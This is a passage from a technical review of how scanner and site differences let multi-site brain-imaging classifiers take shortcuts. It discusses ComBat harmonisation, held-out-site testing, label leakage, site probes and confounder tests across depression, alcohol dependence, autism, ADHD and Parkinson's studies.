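share = (sum over sites of patients × controls / people) / (all patients × all controls / all people)

For the 30 cohorts this is 1,109/1,312, or 85%. If the score of 0.639 came entirely from signs of depression that are the same at every site, and the model's output follows a bell curve in each group, losing 15% of the difference would lower balanced accuracy to about 0.62. It fell to 0.525. The calculation treats ComBat as simple centring, but the gap is too large for that simplification to explain.

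The scores at held-out sites are harder to interpret because a model could detect depression well and still fail at a new hospital whose scanner gives lower cortical thickness measurements. ComBat should correct this shift by adjusting the test site's data to match the training data, but accuracy did not improve. Models trained and tested within a single site avoid the problem, and in the larger cohorts they scored only 0.50 to 0.55.

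Tuning may have put the models at a disadvantage on held-out sites. The researchers tuned the classifiers' settings on random splits of the training data, even when the final test used new sites, and this favours settings that exploit site differences. It doesn't explain the result with equalised numbers, though, because exploiting site differences would not have helped there.

These results support the shortcut explanation, but they don't show that depression has no effect on these features. With 5,365 people, the sampling error of balanced accuracy is under one percentage point, so a score of 0.525 may reflect a faint sign of the illness or a site difference that ComBat missed. Either would be far too weak to diagnose individuals.

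### Misleading differences between patient groups

Site effects can also create false findings about the illness. In the mixed-site split, Belov and colleagues could distinguish patients taking antidepressants from controls with a balanced accuracy of 0.716, compared with 0.564 for patients not taking them. This gap nearly disappeared after ComBat (0.534 and 0.529) and with held-out sites and no ComBat (0.560 and 0.564). From the mixed-site results alone, a reader could wrongly conclude that the drugs change the brain, or that patients who need them have a more visible form of depression.

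The same happened with recurrent depression, where the score was 0.644, compared with 0.559 for a first episode. After ComBat, the scores were 0.520 and 0.518. Sites differ in which patients they recruit, so restricting the analysis to one type of patient also changes how much each site contributes, and therefore how useful the shortcut is.

### More detail and a neural network

Averaging over brain regions might have hidden the effects of depression, so Goya-Maldonado and colleagues measured thickness, curvature and the depth of the brain's folds at about 75,500 points on the cortex in 2,772 people with depression and 4,240 controls. They compared a linear support vector machine, which separates two groups with a flat boundary, with DenseNet, a neural network first trained on ordinary photographs. They flattened the cortex into images so that DenseNet could process it.

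| Balanced accuracy | Support vector machine | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed-site split | 0.551 | 0.578 |
| Mixed-site split, with ComBat | 0.478 | 0.561 |
| Held-out-site split | 0.528 | 0.512 |
| Held-out-site split, with ComBat | 0.520 | 0.508 |

The added detail did not help at new sites. When the researchers balanced patients and controls within each site, both models again scored close to chance in the mixed-site split.

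DenseNet's results show a weakness in using ComBat as a check. Its mixed-site score hardly changed after ComBat, which should mean that the score did not come from scanner differences. But the same network performed at chance on held-out sites. Goya-Maldonado and colleagues suggest that nonlinear site differences remained after the correction and that DenseNet could use them. The effect is small, at six points above chance, but it shows that a stable score after ComBat does not prove the network detected a sign of illness.

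One recommendation is to use ComBat only with models that are closer to linear, and to give complex models the site as an extra input. Adding site as an input is risky for diagnosis because the model can use it as a shortcut, and the input has no useful value for a hospital that wasn't in the training data.

### Adding sites with only patients or only controls

Alcohol dependence, which has a stronger effect on the brain, gives a different pattern. In *Predicting alcohol dependence from multi-site brain structural measures*, Hahn, Mackey and colleagues (2020) studied 2,034 people from 27 sites, using 150 FreeSurfer measurements. They set aside three sites for a final test. Of the 24 training sites, five had both patients and controls, three had only patients and 16 had only controls.

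They trained models on the five sites that had both patients and controls, then added the other sites in stages. At each stage they calculated the AUC with a mixed-site split and by leaving out one site at a time. Only the original five sites could be held out, because an AUC needs both patients and controls. The table shows the results for logistic regression; the other two classifiers gave similar results.

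| Training data | AUC, mixed-site split | AUC, held-out sites |
|---|---|---|
| Five sites with both groups | 0.723 | 0.644 |
| Plus three patient-only sites | 0.907 | 0.560 |
| Plus 16 control-only sites | 0.917 | 0.636 |

Adding three patient-only sites raised the mixed-site score by 0.18 and lowered the held-out score by 0.08. Someone who saw only the mixed-site scores would think the extra data had greatly improved the model. The held-out scores are imprecise, since each is an average over five sites with a between-site standard deviation of up to 0.19, but the gap of 0.28 on the full data is too large to ignore.

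A model trained on all 24 sites scored 0.697 on the three sites set aside at the start, so its held-out estimate of 0.636 was more realistic than its mixed-site estimate of 0.917. Training on just the five sites with both patients and controls gave 0.717, so the 19 extra sites had not helped. The control-only sites did offset some of the damage from the patient-only sites, since leaving out the control-only sites lowered the score to 0.647. Hahn and colleagues suggest that extra controls make the two groups more equal in size, and that a greater variety of sites makes any one site harder for the model to exploit.

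Unlike the depression models, these models stayed well above chance at new hospitals. They had learned both site differences and signs of alcohol dependence, and a better procedure could favour the signs of dependence. To find sets of features that predicted the diagnosis at left-out sites, the researchers used a program that repeatedly varied and recombined the most successful sets. This led to four features: the thickness of two regions at the front of the brain, the area of a region in the temporal lobe, and the volume of the left putamen. A model using only these scored 0.768 on the three new sites. Different cut-offs for including a feature gave models with three features, which scored 0.782, and five features, which scored 0.737. All of these beat the model that used every feature.

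The study did not use ComBat. Most sites had only patients or only controls, so ComBat without diagnosis as a covariate would have removed most of the difference between the two groups. Selecting features by their performance at left-out sites reduced the dependence on site without that loss.

### When site labels do nearly as well as scans

In *A general prediction model for the detection of ADHD and Autism*, Sen, Borle and colleagues (2018) trained models on structural and functional scans from the public ADHD-200 and ABIDE collections, using mixed-site splits. They then tested how much site alone could predict by training a simple model whose only input was where each person had been scanned.

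| Accuracy | ADHD | Autism |
|---|---|---|
| Calling everyone a control | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| Site label only | 66.0% | 55.0% |
| Scans | 67.4% | 64.3% |
| Scans, equal numbers of patients and controls at each test site | 69.9% | 63.5% |

Sen and colleagues describe predictions from scans as much more accurate than predictions from site labels for both autism and ADHD. That is fair for autism, but for ADHD the difference is 1.4 percentage points in a test set of 171 people, or about two people. On those figures alone, the ADHD model could be recognising only sites.

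The last row is evidence against this. The researchers drew new test sets with equal numbers of patients and controls at each site and applied the models they had already trained. The site-only rule can't exceed 50% on these sets. The scan-based models kept their accuracy, so they must have relied largely on differences between people at the same site. Two models can therefore reach the same score in different ways, and a high score from site labels shows only that a shortcut was available.

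Balancing the test set takes much less work than retraining, but it means dropping people, which makes a small test set smaller. The sites were also all in the training data, so the result doesn't show what would happen at a new one. Sen and colleagues cite work by Abraham and colleagues that did test this. They trained on 15 of 16 sites in a more strictly checked version of the autism data, tested on the remaining one, and averaged 66.8% accuracy. Some signs of autism in functional scans thus seem to carry over to new sites, though an accuracy of two in three is too low for diagnosis.

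### Scoring within each site

Within-site scoring compares patients only with controls from the same site. Researchers can train a separate model at each site, as Belov and colleagues did, or train one model on pooled data and calculate its AUC separately at each site. The second approach uses far more training data, and with it a rule that predicts diagnosis from site alone gets an AUC of exactly 0.5 at every site. If a scanner shifts everyone's score by the same amount, the AUC for that site stays the same because the ranking doesn't change.

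Saqib and Horovitz (2024), in *Harmonization for Parkinson's Disease Multi-Dataset T1 MRI Morphometry Classification*, used structural scans of 216 patients with Parkinson's disease and 156 controls from 11 scanners. Separate models for each scanner had an average AUC of 0.651, but individual values ranged from 0.486 to 1.000. The perfect score came from a dataset of 42 people, and the researchers think it probably reflects overfitting, in which a model learns chance features of a small sample. A model trained on all the scanners scored 0.564 on the same dataset. Small sites can therefore produce high within-site scores by chance, and averages over many sites are more trustworthy.

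Within-site scoring also misses leaked labels, because the leak changes patients and controls differently at the same site. The best pooled models had an average within-scanner AUC of 0.62 on unharmonised data and 0.61 after ComBat without the diagnosis. When ComBat received the diagnosis as a covariate, the average rose to 0.85. Saqib and Horovitz attribute the rise to leaked labels, even though they estimated the correction from the training data only. On the final test set of 71 people, the best model reached an AUC of 0.902 when ComBat received the diagnosis, and the best model without it reached 0.550.

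Within-site scoring also does not protect against differences inside a hospital. If a hospital scanned its patients before a software upgrade and its controls afterwards, the two groups differ for technical reasons even though they share a site label.

### What the choice of split can and cannot show

A mixed-site split is a legitimate test of how well a model works on more people from the same hospitals, but not of how well it works at new ones. Holding out whole sites tests that, but the result depends on which sites the researchers have, and several things change at once. In the depression study, the ten parts of the mixed-site split each had 531 to 541 people, of whom 39% to 44% were patients. The parts of the held-out-site split had 377 to 1,229 people, of whom 23% to 68% were patients. A low score on held-out sites could come from a new scanner, different patients, or a less suitable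 training set.

Sites with different labels can also share data. *M2LG-DG* (2026), which presents a method for diagnosing depression from functional scans, excludes one site from a collection of 1,300 patients and 1,128 controls because that site's data duplicated another's. If both sites had stayed in, a model tested on one held-out site could have been trained on the same people.

### A depression marker tested at new hospitals

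The strongest counter-example to the structural studies of depression uses functional scans. In *Generalizable brain network markers of major depressive disorder across multiple imaging sites*, Yamashita, Sakai and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier on 149 patients and 564 controls from four Japanese sites. They used travelling subjects to remove measurement bias from the data, which covered 71,631 connections between brain regions. Their method, a form of logistic regression that gives most features a weight of zero, consistently selected 25 of these connections.

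They then tested the classifier on 236 patients and 285 controls from five other sites, one of them outside Japan.

| | Training sites, cross-validated | Five new sites |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66% | 66% |
| AUC | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Patients correctly classified | 72% | 72% |
| Controls correctly classified | 65% | 61% |

The results at the training sites are not convincing on their own. One of the four sites had no patients and another had only 17 among 186 people, so labelling everyone at those two sites healthy and everyone at the other two depressed gives a balanced accuracy of 0.68, as good as the classifier's. But that rule does not help at the five new sites, where the classifier did about as well as before. The structural models for depression had lost nearly all their accuracy when tested at new sites.

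However, the test at the new sites had the same kind of leakage as the Parkinson's study. No travelling subjects had visited these sites, so Yamashita and colleagues harmonised the new data with ComBat and included each person's diagnosis and depression score as covariates. They report that harmonisation significantly improved performance at the new sites, so some of the AUC of 0.74 may come from the labels. The leak was probably less damaging than in the Parkinson's study because the classifier was already fixed and could not learn to exploit it. But ComBat can still move patients and controls apart along the connections that the classifier uses, so the published AUC is an upper estimate of what a clinic could expect.

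They also applied the classifier to 411 scans of the nine healthy travelling subjects from the 2019 harmonisation study, and it classified them as healthy about 85% of the time. For a given man, the output varied less between sites (a variance of 0.0037) than between repeated scans at one site (0.0055), so changing scanner affected it less than ordinary noise did. The test isn't fully independent, because the same men had supplied the data for the travelling-subject correction. It also can't show whether the classifier recognises depression.

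It is also unclear what the classifier detects. Its output did not rise with the severity of patients' symptoms, and it classified 76% of people with schizophrenia as depressed. It may respond to something that several psychiatric disorders share, or to another difference between patients and volunteers, such as medication. The researchers argue against medication because the classifier did equally well on milder cases, who took fewer antidepressants. The result still shows that a depression classifier need not fail at new hospitals, but the evidence would be much stronger if the result held in a repeat test without the diagnosis in ComBat.

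### Reading the results together

In the table, "after ComBat" means the score in a mixed-site split when ComBat does not receive the diagnosis, except in the last row. A dash means the result does not affect the interpretation.

| Mixed-site | Held-out-site | Within-site | After ComBat | What the pattern supports | Closest example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above chance | Near chance | Near chance | Near chance | The model relied on site and found little or no sign of illness | Depression, regional measurements |
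| High | Lower, but above chance | Above chance | – | The model used both site and signs of illness | Alcohol dependence (within-site not tested) |
| Above chance | Near chance | Above chance | – | Signs of illness exist, but the model's use of them does not transfer; at small sites, suspect overfitting | None of these studies |
| Above chance | Above chance | Above chance | Near chance | ComBat removed signs of illness | None of these studies; likely when sites differ greatly in their share of patients |
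| Above chance | Near chance | – | Above chance | ComBat left site differences that the model could use | Depression, DenseNet |
| Above chance | About the same | Above chance | About the same | Signs of illness carry over to the sites tested | Depression, functional scans, if the result holds without leaked labels |
| – | – | High | High only when ComBat receives the diagnosis | Leaked labels inflated the score | Parkinson's disease |

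## How can one tell whether a model still relies on site?

Testing whether the harmonised data still contain information about site is different from testing whether the diagnostic model uses it. If the data contained no site information, no model could use it, and the second test would be unnecessary. But some usually remains, and it may do no harm, as in Rahbar's segmentation experiment.

### Probing the harmonised data

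One can answer the first question with a site probe, a classifier trained to predict the site from the data. Marzi, Giannelli and colleagues (2024), in *Efficacy of MRI data harmonization in the age of machine learning*, use one in a two-step test. They first train the probe on data harmonised with ComBat. If it does not do significantly better than classifiers trained on shuffled site labels (*p* ≥ 0.05), they conclude that ComBat removed the site effect. If it does, they compare its accuracy with that of a probe trained on the raw data, and conclude from a significant drop that ComBat reduced the effect.

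The test used data from 1,740 healthy people aged 5 to 87 from 36 sites. The features were the thickness of 11 parts of the cortex and, in a separate analysis, the fractal dimension of the same parts, a measure of how intricately the cortex folds. The probe was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. ComBat-GAM preserved the effects of age and sex.

Because ComBat preserves age-related differences, a site that scanned only children stays recognisable even after a perfect correction. Marzi and colleagues therefore shuffled site labels only among people in the same five-year age band. This kept the link between site and age, so the comparison with the shuffled data accounts for it.

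| Ages (number of sites) | Feature | Guessing | Raw data | ComBat before the split | ComBat on training folds only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–13 (11) | Thickness | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 5–13 (11) | Fractal dimension | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 11–20 (9) | Thickness | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| 11–20 (9) | Fractal dimension | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| 18–87 (12) | Thickness | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
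| 18–87 (12) | Fractal dimension | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 5–87 (36) | Thickness | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 5–87 (36) | Fractal dimension | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The figures are balanced accuracies, and only the last column gives a fair estimate of what ComBat achieved. ComBat made sites much harder to recognise in all eight analyses, but the probe's accuracy fell to the level obtained with shuffled labels in only one, the analysis of cortical thickness in adults. By the test's definition, ComBat reduced the site effect in the other seven but did not remove it.

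That verdict may be too harsh. ComBat also preserved the effect of sex, several sites had scanned no women or girls, and the shuffling allowed for age but not for sex, so the probe could have recognised an all-male site from real anatomy. The second step is too easy to pass, because it treats 100 repetitions of cross-validation on the same people as independent. The *p*-value was about 10⁻¹⁸ every time, which is what the test gives when all 100 repetitions show a difference in the same direction.

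Getting a probe to identify hospitals no better than chance is not always the right goal. When people with the illness are concentrated at one hospital, signs of the illness also help to identify that hospital, so a score at chance would suggest that ComBat had removed those signs.

### Why harmonising before the split gives a score below chance

Many studies harmonise all their data before dividing them into training and test sets. This leaks information from the test set into the harmonisation, which lowers the probe's score and makes ComBat look more effective than it is. Among the children, the probe scored 0.09, the same as guessing, compared with 0.13 under the correct procedure. The first step of the test indicated that the site effect had been removed in four or five of the eight analyses with the leak (the paper's text and table differ on one), but in only one without it.

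Marzi and colleagues measured data leakage by simulating cortical thickness data with known site effects. They set half the people aside as an external test set and ran cross-validation on the rest, fitting the harmonisation either before the split into folds or on the training folds only.

| Simulated sites | People per site | Guessing | ComBat before the split | ComBat on training folds only | External half |
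|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 | 0.333 | 0.253 | 0.340 | 0.330 |
| 3 | 250 | 0.333 | 0.288 | 0.320 | 0.321 |
| 36 | 25 | 0.028 | 0.010 | 0.027 | 0.025 |
| 36 | 250 | 0.028 | 0.021 | 0.028 | 0.027 |

With three sites of 25 people each, the leaked score was 0.253, well below the 0.333 expected from guessing. A classifier can only do worse than guessing if something in the data systematically pushes it towards wrong answers, and in this case the correction is the cause.

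Suppose two sites have ten people each, and the correction is simple centring, so each site's values add up to zero. At the first site, the two people in the test set happen to average +0.4, so the eight in the training set must average −0.1. At the second site, the two test people average −0.4, so the eight training people average +0.1. The probe learns to assign low values to the first site and high values to the second. The pattern is reversed in the test set, so the probe tends to get all four people wrong.

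If the correction is estimated from the training set alone, the average of the people in the test set doesn't depend on the average of those in the training set. Scores above and below chance then balance out across splits, so the average score is close to chance. The problem is worst at small sites, where the average of a few people in the test set can be far from zero. In the smallest simulation, only 12 or 13 people per site were left for cross-validation.

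If the data were harmonised before the split, a probe score at chance therefore doesn't show that the site signal is gone, because the leak biases the score downward and may be hiding it. The leak also makes predictions look slightly better. Across all ages, the average error in predicting age from thickness was 7.35 years with the leak and 7.55 without it.

When used correctly, ComBat reduced the probe's accuracy to chance in the simulations but rarely in the real scans. The simulated site effects followed ComBat's own model, in which a site only shifts and rescales each feature. Real sites evidently differ in other ways too, whether in their scanners or their people.

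### Why the probe must be retrained

Marzi and colleagues trained a new probe on the harmonised data. Researchers who harmonise whole images often skip this step and use a frozen probe. They train it once on raw scans, apply it unchanged to the harmonised ones, and conclude that the site effects are gone if its accuracy drops. However, a frozen probe can also fail because the harmonised images look different from the raw scans it was trained on.

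*Frozen Site-Probe Accuracy Is Not a Standalone Harmonization Score* (Islam, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) tested how far such a probe can be trusted, using 1,112 structural scans from the 17 sites of ABIDE I, with one horizontal slice per person. Most of the harmonisation methods were meant to make every scan look as if it came from New York University (NYU), the largest site. The test set was 90 people from the other 16 sites, so guessing the site would give an accuracy of about 0.06.

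Their frozen probe was a standard image classifier that scored 0.95 on raw scans. They retrained it five times using the same procedure, each time with a different random seed, which set the network's starting values and the order of the training examples. They also trained five probes for four times as long, until accuracy stopped changing. In the table below, CycleGAN and StarGAN are neural networks that redraw an image in the style of another collection. Histogram matching adjusts the brightness values of each scan to a common distribution.

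| Images tested | Frozen probe | Same recipe, five seeds | Longer training, five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scans | 0.95 | 0.81–0.98 | 1.00 |
| ComBat, applied to each pixel | 0.27 | 0.26–0.37 | 0.28–0.42 |
| Histogram matching | 0.44 | 0.27–0.59 | 0.55–0.68 |
| CycleGAN | 0.31 | 0.13–0.59 | 0.44–0.54 |
| StarGAN, strong setting | 0.21 | 0.18–0.54 | 0.65–0.81 |
| HACA3 | 0.25 | 0.18–0.37 | 0.23–0.33 |
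| Raw scans, blurred | 0.07 | not tested | not tested |

Probes trained with the same recipe but different seeds scored from 0.13 to 0.59 on the same CycleGAN images. Most readers would take the lowest score as a success and the highest as a failure. The usual safeguards did not reveal this variation. One of the probes scored 0.98 on raw scans but only 0.20 on the CycleGAN images. The frozen probe's 95% confidence interval for those images was 0.25 to 0.37, far narrower than the range across seeds, because it accounts for variation in the choice of test subjects but not in training.

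A frozen probe can fail even when the images haven't been harmonised. Islam and colleagues slightly blurred the raw slices, which moved their brightness values further from NYU's, and the probe's accuracy fell to chance. It assigned almost every blurred image to Yale. It assigned most of the CycleGAN images it misclassified to NYU, as expected if those images had come to resemble NYU's. Checking which site the probe wrongly chooses therefore distinguishes the blur from harmonisation.

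This check does not help with the neural network HACA3, whose output still contained site information. A probe trained on that output scored 0.75, and another that received only each image's histogram, the number of pixels at each brightness, scored 0.71. The earlier results had suggested that the site information was gone, because the frozen probe mistook most of the images it misclassified for NYU images, and longer training gave the same low scores. Cross-validation on all 928 people from the 16 sites gave almost the same gap between the frozen and newly trained probes, 0.25 against 0.77. Part of the frozen probe's drop came from the preparation that HACA3 requires, which evens out brightness and aligns the head to a template. This preparation alone lowered the score from 0.95 to 0.61.

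The other methods showed the same pattern. On images harmonised with histogram matching, CycleGAN and a diffusion model, probes trained on raw slices scored 0.33 to 0.45, and probes trained on the harmonised slices scored 0.87 to 0.91.

A high score from a retrained probe doesn't prove that harmonisation failed, because the probe may be relying on head shape, which no harmonisation method should change. A probe given only the outline of the head scored 0.73 to 0.86, whereas age, sex and diagnosis together gave only 0.22. Islam and colleagues therefore removed the skull and scalp and repeated the comparison. The retrained image probe for HACA3 then did no better than one given only the brain's outline, but site could still be predicted from brightness, with a histogram score of 0.48.

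They recommend that studies report:

1. several well-trained probes, with the training recipe, their accuracy on raw images, the score of a probe trained on shuffled labels, and how closely the output resembles the input;
2. probes trained on the harmonised images, with controls for head shape and brightness;
3. how close the images came to the target site, separately from how much they changed;
4. the uncertainty from the choice of people and, for methods that give a different image each time, from the choice of image.

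The third point matters because a method can score well on resemblance to the original scans by barely changing them. The method whose output was closest to the originals shifted the scans only a quarter as far towards NYU as CycleGAN did.

The study covers one collection, one target site and one slice per person, with between 2 and 15 test subjects from each site. The researchers used their own untuned implementations of every method except HACA3, so the figures can't be used to rank the methods. They do show that a low score from a frozen probe is not evidence of harmonisation.

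### Site differences that ComBat leaves in place

ComBat works on a table of features, where retraining a probe takes seconds. What a retrained probe finds there depends on the kind of classifier, because ComBat adjusts each feature separately. For two features *u* and *v* at one site,

corr((*u* − *a*)/*c*, (*v* − *b*)/*d*) = corr(*u*, *v*)

for any shifts *a* and *b* and any positive scales *c* and *d*. ComBat can't change the correlation between two features within a site, however many scans it has to learn from. (It sets the covariate effects aside first, so strictly this applies to what remains.)

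In the earlier example of two regions, the difference between their thicknesses still has a standard deviation of 0.63 at hospital A and 1.41 at B after ComBat. Assigning people to A if their two thicknesses differ by less than 0.9, and to B otherwise, gives a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 from two features. Logistic regression on the same data would do no better than chance, so a linear probe's failure to identify the hospital is little evidence that a decision tree or a neural network would also fail.

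In the ADNI scans that Chen and colleagues used to test CovBat, a classifier distinguished Siemens scanners from the others with an AUC of 0.89 on raw data, 0.66 after ComBat and 0.46 after CovBat. Identifying the 64 individual sites would have been a stricter test than identifying only the manufacturer.

CovBat takes the main directions of variation from the pooled data and assumes that sites differ only in how much people vary along each one. If a scanner introduces a pattern of variation not found at other sites, CovBat brings the sites closer together but can't fully align them, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They also simulated an illness that changes correlations between brain regions. CovBat then faces the same difficulty that ComBat has with averages, because a difference in correlations between hospitals could be a sign of illness.

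### From the data to the predictions

The second question is whether the diagnostic model uses the site information that remains. Its predictions should differ between sites if the share of people who are ill does, so a difference alone does not show that the model relies on site. A perfect model that used no site information would still call 90% of people at hospital A ill and 10% at hospital B.

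Spisak (2022), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*, proposes a test that takes this into account. The null hypothesis of the partial confounder test is that predictions are independent of site given the target:

*ŷ* ⊥ *c* | *y*

Here *ŷ* is the model's prediction, *c* the site and *y* the true diagnosis. The condition is that predictions should not depend on the hospital, either among patients or among controls. The rule "anyone from A is ill" breaks this condition because it labels every patient at A ill and every patient at B healthy.

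The test needs only three columns of data (diagnosis, prediction and site) and does not require retraining the model. It has four steps.

1. Estimate how likely each site is for patients and for controls. For a variable with categories, such as site, this uses a form of logistic regression.
2. Shuffle the site labels in a way that preserves those probabilities. The program repeatedly picks pairs of people and decides at random whether to exchange their labels.
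3. Measure how strongly the predictions are associated with the real labels and with each shuffled set.
4. The *p*-value is the share of shuffled sets whose association is at least as strong as the real one.

The odds of exchanging the labels of persons *i* and *j* are

*q*(*c*ⱼ | *y*ᵢ) × *q*(*c*ᵢ | *y*ⱼ) / (*q*(*c*ᵢ | *y*ᵢ) × *q*(*c*ⱼ | *y*ⱼ))

where *q* is the probability from the first step. For a patient at A and a patient at B, the odds are even. For a patient at A and a control at B, they are (0.1 × 0.1)/(0.9 × 0.9), or 1 to 81, because the exchange would turn two common combinations into two rare ones. The result is close to shuffling the hospitals among the patients and, separately, among the controls.

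The test makes no assumption about how the predictions are distributed. Spisak shows that this is necessary, because partial rank correlation, a simpler alternative, raises too many false alarms when relationships are even mildly irregular. In simulations, the new test's false alarm rate stayed near 5% except with extremely skewed data. With 1,000 people, the test had at least a 94% chance of detecting a confounder that accounted for about 4% of the variation in predictions. With 100 people, it had a 75 to 98% chance of detecting one that accounted for about 12%. These confounders were single numbers or had two categories, so the test's power could be different in a study with 20 small sites.

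### What the test found in autism scans

Spisak applied the test to models that diagnose autism from the functional scans of 866 people in ABIDE, and estimated each correction on the training folds only. Regression here simply centres the data.

| Correction for centre | Association between predictions and centre (R²) | *p*, partial confounder test | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.169 | < 0.0001 | 0.71 |
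| Regression | 0.004 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| ComBat | 0.050 | 0.009 | 0.75 |

The uncorrected model clearly relied on site. Its predictions were so far off at some centres that, depending on the cut-off, it might have classified everyone from Carnegie Mellon University as a control. ComBat removed most of this dependence, but some remained, possibly because of how ComBat shrinks site-effect estimates at small sites.

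Reliance on site did not inflate the score here, since the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.75 once the corrections had weakened that reliance. Site and diagnosis were only loosely related in these data (R² = 0.019), so knowing the site hardly helped to predict autism, and the scanner's influence on the predictions was mostly noise. A significant result therefore shows that predictions depend on site, not that the reported accuracy is too high. Reliance on site inflates accuracy only if site also predicts the diagnosis, which is easy to check from a table of patients and controls at each site.

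The *p*-value of 1.0 after regression means that practically every shuffled set of labels was more strongly associated with the predictions than the real labels were. Random differences between groups of people should leave some association, but centring every site probably removed those differences as well. The test can't detect this over-correction because it is sensitive only to too much dependence on site.

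ComBat did better with a different nuisance variable, the period in which each person was scanned. In 999 people from the Human Connectome Project, scanning period biased a model that predicted intelligence test scores, but after ComBat the test detected no such bias (*p* = 0.65).

### Limits of the confounder test

The test is least useful when diagnosis and hospital are most closely linked, which is also when a model is most likely to rely on site. If A had only patients and B only controls, the shuffling couldn't move anyone between hospitals, because no patient could plausibly come from B. Every shuffled set would be the same as the original, and *p* would be 1 even for a model whose predictions depend only on the hospital. When the overlap is small, the result depends on a few people. In the example of hospitals A and B, these are mainly the 10 patients at B and the 10 controls at A.

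The test can also flag a sound model. If hospital A is a specialist clinic whose patients are more severely ill than those at hospital B, a model that correctly detects severity will give A's patients higher scores. Its predictions will then differ by site among patients with the same diagnosis, even though the model uses no shortcut. Adding severity to the model of who attends which site would help, if both hospitals recorded it in the same way.

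As with any significance test, a large study can detect a dependence too small to matter, and a small study can miss a serious one. Spisak leaves open how much remaining bias in the autism model would be harmful, which depends on where the model will be used. Rao, Monteiro and Mourao-Miranda (2017), in *Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds*, define a confound as a variable that affects the scans and whose association with the target differs between the study and the population where the model will be applied. By this definition, age is not a confound if patients are older than controls by the same amount in the study and in the clinic. Scanner differences are almost always confounds, because the link between one hospital's scanner and its proportion of patients doesn't hold at other hospitals. But data from the study alone can't show what the association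 will be elsewhere.

Spisak also describes a full confounder test, whose null hypothesis is that predictions are independent of the diagnosis given the site, so the model could be using site alone. The test would not reject this hypothesis for the rule for hospitals A and B, because that rule gives everyone in the same hospital the same label. Spisak considers this test less useful in practice, but it suits a claim about diagnosis well. A significant result, like within-site scoring, shows that the model can distinguish patients from controls at the same site. *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features* (2026), which uses scans from the UK Biobank, applies both tests. A model that fails the partial test and passes the full one uses both site and real differences between people.

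### Data with a known answer

With real scans, nobody knows how much of a model's accuracy should survive harmonisation. Solanes, Palau and colleagues (2021), in *Biased accuracy in multisite machine-learning studies due to incomplete removal*, warned that accuracy can remain biased after researchers remove site effects from the data, unless they also control for site when they estimate the accuracy. Solanes, Gosling and colleagues (2023), in *Removing the effects of the site in brain imaging machine-learning*, introduced MAREoS ("methods aiming to remove the effects of site"), a benchmark in which the accuracy that should survive is known.

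The benchmark consists of eight simulated datasets, each with about 1,000 people from eight sites and features that imitate thicknesses, areas and volumes. Only illness predicts the label in four datasets, and only site does in the other four. The illness signal is unrelated to site, according to the documentation of uniharmony, a software package that distributes the data. Two datasets of each kind contain simple effects, which are visible in single features, and the other two contain interactions, which appear only when a model combines features.

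A good harmonisation method should leave accuracy unchanged on the illness-only data and reduce it to chance on the site-only data. A method that removes too little fails on the second kind, and one that removes too much fails on the first. Without any correction, a random forest, which averages many decision trees, gave Nieto and colleagues these results:

| What predicts the label | Balanced accuracy in the two datasets |
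|---|---|
| Illness, simple effect | 73% and 83% |
| Illness, interaction | 79% and 72% |
| Site, simple effect | 76% and 75% |
| Site, interaction | 77% and 83% |

Nobody could tell from these scores which models had learned about an illness and which had learned only about hospitals.

Solanes and colleagues found that ComBat removed the simple site effects, which is enough for the lasso, a linear method that ignores most features. It left complex effects that could still bias a standard support vector machine. ComBat adjusts features one at a time, so it misses interactions between them. The finding is consistent with what happens to correlations and with the DenseNet result in the study of depression. Whether ComBat is adequate therefore depends on the model trained on the harmonised data. PrettYharmonize, which Nieto and colleagues tested on the same data, also left more site signal in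 the interaction datasets than in the simple ones.

MAREoS tests methods for removing site effects, not particular diagnostic models. None of its datasets contains both a signal of illness and a signal of site, so a method could score perfectly and still remove signs of illness in the hardest case, when diagnosis and hospital are correlated.

Researchers can make a site-only dataset from their own scans by shuffling the diagnoses within each site, as Radua and colleagues did to count false positives. This destroys any link between the scans and the illness but keeps each site's share of patients. They can then harmonise, train and test as before, with a mixed-site split. Any accuracy that stays reliably above chance over many shuffles can't come from the illness. For hospitals A and B without harmonisation, a model that recognised the hospital would still score 0.9.

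## Can ComBat adjust scans from a hospital that was not in the training data?

Standard ComBat cannot adjust a scan from a new hospital, because it has no estimate of that hospital's shift and scale. Several extensions can, but nearly all first need scans from the new hospital, usually of healthy people. A score on harmonised data therefore applies only to clinics that can make the same adjustment.

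### The first patient

ComBat needs data from every site during training, which the software guide *ComBat and neuroComBat* lists as the closed-set assumption. Suppose a finished model goes to hospital C, where the first patient is the 60-year-old from the earlier example. Their cortex measures 2.55 mm and ComBat's model predicts 2.46 mm, a difference of 0.9σ. C's scanner may overestimate thickness or the patient may have a thick cortex, and we can't tell which from one scan. If we estimated the site's raw shift from this scan alone, it would equal the patient's own deviation from the prediction. Subtracting all of it would give the first patient at any new hospital the average thickness for their age, whatever their illness. We also can't estimate the spread of a site's measurements from a single scan.

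The same limit affects tests that leave a whole site out of the training set. In September 2026 Brainder, a brain-imaging website, published two MATLAB functions, one that fits ComBat to a training set and one that applies the result unchanged to a test set. Every site in the test set must also be in the training set, so the functions do not work for these tests.

Researchers who combine ComBat with held-out sites must therefore choose how to treat the held-out site's scans. They can leave the scans unadjusted, or fit ComBat to all the sites together, which lets the test scans influence the training data. They can also keep the training data fixed and estimate the held-out site's shift and scale from its own scans, as in the ENIGMA studies of depression. This last procedure imitates a hospital that has already scanned many people rather than one receiving its first patient.

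### Adjusting a clinic to a fixed reference

Jodoin and colleagues tested how many local scans Pairwise-ComBat needs to adjust a clinic's measurements to a fixed reference dataset. They took diffusion measurements from 441 healthy people in a Cambridge study of ageing, kept 100 people as the reference, and altered the values of the other 341 by known amounts, as if a second scanner had measured them. With fewer than eight scans from this artificial site, the correction fitted those people but not others. It was reasonable with 16 to 32 scans and close to the best possible with 64.

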